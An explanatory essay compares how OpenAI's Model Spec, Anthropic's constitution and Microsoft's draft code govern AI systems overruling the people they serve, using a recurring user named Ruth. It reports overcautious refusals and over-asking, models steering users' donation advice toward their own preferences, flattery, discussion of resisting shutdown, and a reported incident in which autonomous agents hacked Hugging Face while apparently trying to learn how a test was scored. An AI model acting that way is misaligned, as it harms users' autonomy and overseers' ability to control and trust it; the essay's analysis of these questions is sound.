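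Designers can also treat orders to stop differently from orders to act. An assistant that shuts down when a thief tells it to does much less harm than one that sends him Ruth's savings. So it could accept almost any order to stop, while refusing to take part in theft or violence. AI companies have to draw similar lines in the rules they publish for their models. But if the assistant may also refuse for Ruth's own good, it can again keep her from giving money to her sister.

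## What developers tell their models to do, and what the models do

AI companies settle some of these cases in the rules they publish for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec tells GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, to warn people about choices they may regret and then let them decide. Anthropic leaves more to the judgment of its Claude models, and Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct that puts human control first. Companies still have to train their models to follow such rules, and training works imperfectly.

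### Which instructions GPT follows

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. The revision of October 29, 2026 is the eighth version, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls the chain of command, and assigns each of its own rules to one of five levels:

- root rules, which nothing in a conversation can override;
- system rules, which OpenAI sets according to the product or the user's age;
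- developer rules, which companies that build products on GPT can change;
- user rules, which a user can switch off by explicitly saying so;
- guidelines, which give way when the context makes it clear that the user wants something else.

OpenAI wants to keep as many rules as possible at the lowest level, to give users the most freedom and avoid overprotecting them. The rules that users can't change are mostly prohibitions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says they cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command. None of these rules would normally stop Ruth from sending her manager a rude email.

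OpenAI also gives an example of a lawful choice that many people disapprove of. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under OpenAI's rules, GPT should write the plan without first making the user defend the ethics of the business.

### When GPT expects someone to regret a choice

OpenAI says that a model that follows instructions only literally will be least useful in situations nobody foresaw, but that a model that privately decides what people really want takes their decisions away from them. OpenAI therefore tells GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. As Mowshowitz notes, GPT should check with the user if it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection.

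GPT may therefore use its guess at Ruth's idealized preference to decide whether to ask her a question, but her stated wish decides what happens. With her email, this would work as follows:

1. GPT has read the slides and expects that Ruth would drop the email if she had seen them.
2. It tells her that the slides credit her and asks whether she still wants to send it.
3. She reads them and says yes.
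4. It sends the email.

If GPT were 99% sure rather than 70% sure that she would regret the email, it would have reason to warn her more clearly, but not to refuse. The robot in Milli and colleagues' model, by contrast, would overrule her once it was confident enough. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as telling the AI to warn people that they are being idiots, then let them go ahead.

OpenAI wants GPT to treat instructions from developers and OpenAI, including those in the Model Spec, the same way it treats Ruth's stated wishes. Otherwise GPT could respect her wishes but ignore OpenAI's rules whenever it thought a wiser OpenAI would have written different ones. It could then ignore any rule, including the one that protects Ruth.

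Warnings can be annoying, and OpenAI tells GPT not to turn a request for help into an unsolicited lecture. When people ask GPT to do something they have said they want to learn to do themselves, it should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing over the task and working on it together. Someone who is learning French but needs a letter to a French landlord tonight can choose to have GPT write it.

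### What GPT may do with what it remembers

The October revision adds a section on context, which includes past conversations, files and anything else GPT knows about a user. In one example, GPT helps someone compare job offers. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that GPT may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes its assumptions clear and lets the person correct them.

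Suppose Ruth has two job offers. One pays $90,000 but involves late evenings, and the other pays $80,000 with fixed hours. Last year she told GPT she wanted predictable hours because she was taking an evening class, which has since ended. If GPT silently ranks the second job higher, she may take it without learning why GPT recommended it. She can correct GPT in one sentence if it says it assumed she still wants fixed hours. Such corrections matter because models often fall back on outdated preferences, as Li and colleagues found.

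OpenAI also tells GPT to distinguish what a user said from what GPT inferred. Ruth can easily reject a guess about her priorities if she knows it is a guess. If GPT presents it as something she once said, she may assume she has forgotten saying it.

In another example, a user asks GPT to order chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for less than $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy, which the user has never told GPT about.

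| What GPT does | OpenAI's verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| mentions the old order and asks whether to add a note about the allergy | good | the user decides, knowing what GPT has found |
| places the order without mentioning the allergy | bad | it ignores information that could be important |
| places the order and adds a note about the allergy | bad | it gives the restaurant medical information without asking |

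Most people with a peanut allergy would probably be glad of the note. But adding it is a little like quietly moving Fred's diamond into the box he asked for, because it gives the user what they would want by making a decision for them. GPT could also be wrong, since the allergy in the old order might have been a guest's. Asking takes a few seconds, and a missed allergy could kill someone, so GPT should ask even if it is fairly sure of the answer.

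Mowshowitz agrees with the principle but finds the example strange. Pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts, so someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it from a random restaurant. But the strangeness is also a reason for GPT to ask, because either the user has overlooked something dangerous or GPT has misunderstood whose allergy it was, and GPT can't tell which. This is a user rule, so people who dislike such questions can tell GPT to stop asking them.

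In a third example, a user who once told GPT that they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. GPT should present the arguments on both sides unless the user has asked for a partisan account. If it slanted the answer without saying so, the user wouldn't know to object, much as Ruth wouldn't if an assistant filtered her inbox. Clubic reports that OpenAI never wants users to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization.

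### The user who asked to be kept from sweets

A user might ask GPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, then later ask it for a lava cake. OpenAI treats it as a violation if GPT orders the cake at once, which ignores the earlier request, or flatly refuses, which gives that request too much weight. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT should ask whether the cake is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a while before deciding.

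The chain of command explains why the user gets the cake after confirming. Both orders come from the user, so they have the same authority, which means the later one replaces the earlier one. If the user mentions the earlier request and orders the cake anyway, GPT doesn't need to ask for confirmation.

Mowshowitz accepts this as one valid approach but thinks people should at least be able to set themselves a rule that takes considerable effort to undo. Under OpenAI's rule, the earlier request only leads the model to ask one question. Someone with a craving can answer it in a second, and the people who most need the limit may be the quickest to say yes.

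OpenAI's rule has advantages too. GPT has only a few typed words to go on, so it often can't tell whether someone wants a cake because of a craving or for a birthday. If it could hold people to their old instructions, it would have to judge when those instructions still applied, which is the kind of discretion a Ulysses contract is supposed to limit. Refusing someone a cake does little harm, but an AI that enforced an old spending limit could stop a person from paying for an urgent repair.

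A company could offer firmer limits without any change to OpenAI's rule, because GPT ranks developers' instructions above users'. For example, it could build a shopping assistant on GPT that holds every order for sweets until the next morning. Customers couldn't get GPT to skip the delay, but they could cancel the service on a calm day. Ruth could choose a mail service that holds every email she writes after nine at night.

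### Limits that GPT must keep even when breaking them would help

OpenAI's rules are stricter when GPT acts as an agent, making bookings or payments for someone. For example, before booking a business trip to London, GPT should propose clear limits, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. According to Clubic, GPT must then stay within these limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests.

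Suppose Ruth agrees to that budget, and the best trip GPT can find within it costs $3,900 and includes a night in an airport. For $4,100 she could fly direct and arrive rested for an important meeting. GPT may be right that she would gladly pay the extra $200, but it still has to ask her. If she is asleep and the fare is about to expire, she may lose it. OpenAI accepts such losses so that people can rely on the limits they set.

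In a second case, a user tells GPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. GPT may not invent a death. It must admit it has failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. Forbidding the lie goes against the user's literal instruction, but it isn't paternalism, because it protects the airline from fraud.

A third user has authorized GPT to pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. One month, the supplier's bank details change. GPT should stop, although the user's permission seems to cover the payment. This is interference for the user's own good, but most soft paternalists would accept it because new bank details are a common sign of fraud, the user may not have noticed them, and the payment can go ahead as soon as the user approves it.

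### Why OpenAI does not want GPT to pursue humanity's good

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that this is its own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would have to decide moral questions for everyone.

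Even a very intelligent model may not be able to work out for itself what is good for people, because people disagree about what it means for a model to be helpful and safe, and intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. OpenAI thinks intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a subject like mathematics, where answers are right or wrong.

This policy removes one of the main reasons an AI might have for overruling people. An AI that pursued humanity's extrapolated wishes would have to judge whether disobeying each order would be better for humanity. OpenAI doesn't want GPT to make that judgment, so it accepts that GPT will help with some lawful projects that do more harm than good, perhaps including the tobacco company's.

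OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also includes the goal of maintaining the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. A refusal that seems to be for Ruth's good could instead be meant to protect OpenAI. Publishing the rules helps her a little, because she can check whether OpenAI intended the refusal. OpenAI has also publicly committed to optimizing GPT's answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

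In October, OpenAI added a root rule about accepting correction. GPT must cooperate when authorized people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or stop it, and must not hide relevant information from them or indirectly get around their oversight. The rule also covers people's control over future models. GPT may object only through legitimate channels. OpenAI had already told GPT not to make evading shutdown a goal, but the earlier version of its rules had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

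OpenAI made the new rule because GPT's judgment can be wrong even when GPT is confident. The rule is therefore supposed to hold however confident GPT is, whereas the robot's deference in the off-switch game depends on how confident the robot is. OpenAI can only train GPT to follow a written rule and test whether it does, so it has no proof like Nayebi's that the rule will hold.

### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code

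Anthropic wrote its rules, *Claude's Constitution*, mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and explains its reasons at length, as *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference.

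In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to care about their long-term well-being. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude has to weigh their welfare against their autonomy. Anthropic thinks Claude should generally favour autonomy, and it considers paternalism and moralizing disrespectful.

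Claude may also object to instructions and openly decline to take part in something it considers seriously unethical. But it may not use deception or sabotage, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic wants this to hold even when Claude is confident that resisting would be right. One of its reasons is that people don't have the same evidence as Claude and need to be able to trust it anyway, as Ruth does with her assistant.

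Some people think Anthropic's approach is riskier than OpenAI's. A comment on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong post, reports the argument that an AI with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good than an AI that only carries out its current instructions can.

The two companies differ less than this suggests, because Anthropic also restricts how Claude may act on its values, and OpenAI wants more than obedience. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced OpenAI's October revision, says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Both companies therefore train models to have some idea of what is good for people, but also try to stop them from imposing it.

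Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

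### One request under three sets of rules

Suppose Ruth again orders an AI agent to put $40,000 into her sister's restaurant, this time by Friday, and repeats the order after a warning. Her bank blocks the payment because it exceeds her account's daily limit of $10,000. The agent could raise the limit in her account settings, but she hasn't told it to. The answers below are inferences from the three companies' rules, which don't cover this exact case.

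| | OpenAI's GPT | Anthropic's Claude | A model under Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth repeats the order after the warning | makes the payment, because its prediction of regret is not her decision | probably makes the payment, after weighing her welfare against her autonomy | probably makes the payment, if human control includes her control of her own money |
| The bank's limit blocks the payment | asks her before changing the limit | asks her before changing the limit | reports that it has failed, unless she changes the limit |
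| Ruth tells it to stop | stops | stops | stops |

In an ordinary case like this one, all three would probably do what Ruth wants. They differ more in their reasons, which would matter if the details changed. If the $40,000 was meant for an operation Ruth needs, OpenAI's rule would give GPT reason to warn her much more strongly, but GPT still couldn't substitute its prediction that she'll regret the payment for her own decision. Claude has to weigh her welfare, so it would have more room to decline to make the payment, though it should tell her that it is declining.

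Ruth can predict what GPT should do more easily than what Claude should do. If GPT overrides an order she has confirmed, and no hard rule applies, she knows something has gone wrong, whereas a refusal from Claude could be intended behavior. But judgment works better when a confirmation means little, for instance when a user in a severe mental health crisis says yes to every question.

Microsoft's draft differs most clearly when the bank blocks the payment. A model with a strong drive to finish its task has a reason to get around the limit, and could justify this on the grounds that Ruth would approve. Under the draft, it should accept failure instead. Ruth might miss the Friday deadline, but she could raise the limit herself if she learned about the problem in time. OpenAI's rules lead to a similar result through a different requirement, that GPT get explicit permission for side effects that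 burden a user much more than the request implies.

### How closely models follow the rules

OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and gives several reasons. It usually writes rules up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can accidentally teach models to break the rules, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in a new situation. For example, a model might learn to send a user's angry emails because the ones in its training examples were harmless, rather than because the decision belongs to the user.

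Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on scenarios covering as many of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and the later GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules.

These scores are only a rough guide to how often models overrule people. They cover the whole Spec, including style and factual accuracy, so a model could score well overall and still do badly on the few scenarios about deference. Guo and Wolfe ran the tests in March 2026, before OpenAI added its rules on context and accepting correction, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

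A model can also fail people by giving in to them too easily. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' rules, points out that the Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o. Developers can also overcorrect for this fault, as the complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant suggest. Measuring only how often a model agrees with people, or only how often it objects, would miss one of these faults.

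Models can influence people's decisions without overriding them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that five models gave donation advice that matched the models' own preferences, even when the users had other priorities. The users could still donate as they liked. But if an AI that prefers medical research steers someone who wants to help animals towards that cause, they may donate to it and believe that the choice was entirely their own. Such advice falls short of OpenAI's aim for GPT to help people pursue what matters to them.

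Models may also keep quiet when they should speak up. For example, Ruth's assistant might obey her by sending her email without mentioning the slides, which wouldn't help her decide. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a post from the research group Forethought, proposes rules for AIs in this role. It describes the AI as a "thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", which often means asking questions before giving advice. When the post's author gave example questions to leading models, the models raised important considerations less often than the author wanted. This is one person's judgment, but it suggests that models don't reliably give the warnings on which OpenAI's approach depends. The author also warns that an AI that raises too many points can become annoying or seem to push an agenda.

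Models can also ask too many questions. When Zhang and colleagues limited questions, the models lost little of the benefit, which suggests that many of the questions models ask without a limit are not worth the interruption. But those tests measured how well models found out what users wanted, not whether they complied when a user wanted something unwise.

In the most serious known violation of limits, an autonomous AI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, according to an OpenAI disclosure reported by CNA. The attack had nothing to do with anyone's welfare; the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined it and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. It took place in July 2026, before the October rules, so it can't show how well models follow them. OpenAI now tells GPT to treat the side effects of its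 actions as real even when it seems to be in a test, and to stop and alert people if it discovers that tests of models are running without supervision.

The attack is poor evidence about how often a model would overrule someone like Ruth out of concern for her. But it shows that a developer can't assume its models will stay within their limits when they have a strong reason not to, and concern for a user could be such a reason.

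A product could override people even if its model followed every rule. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory, monitoring and the enforcement of company policies. For example, ChatGPT switched users to a more careful model, which did not require either model to disobey anyone.
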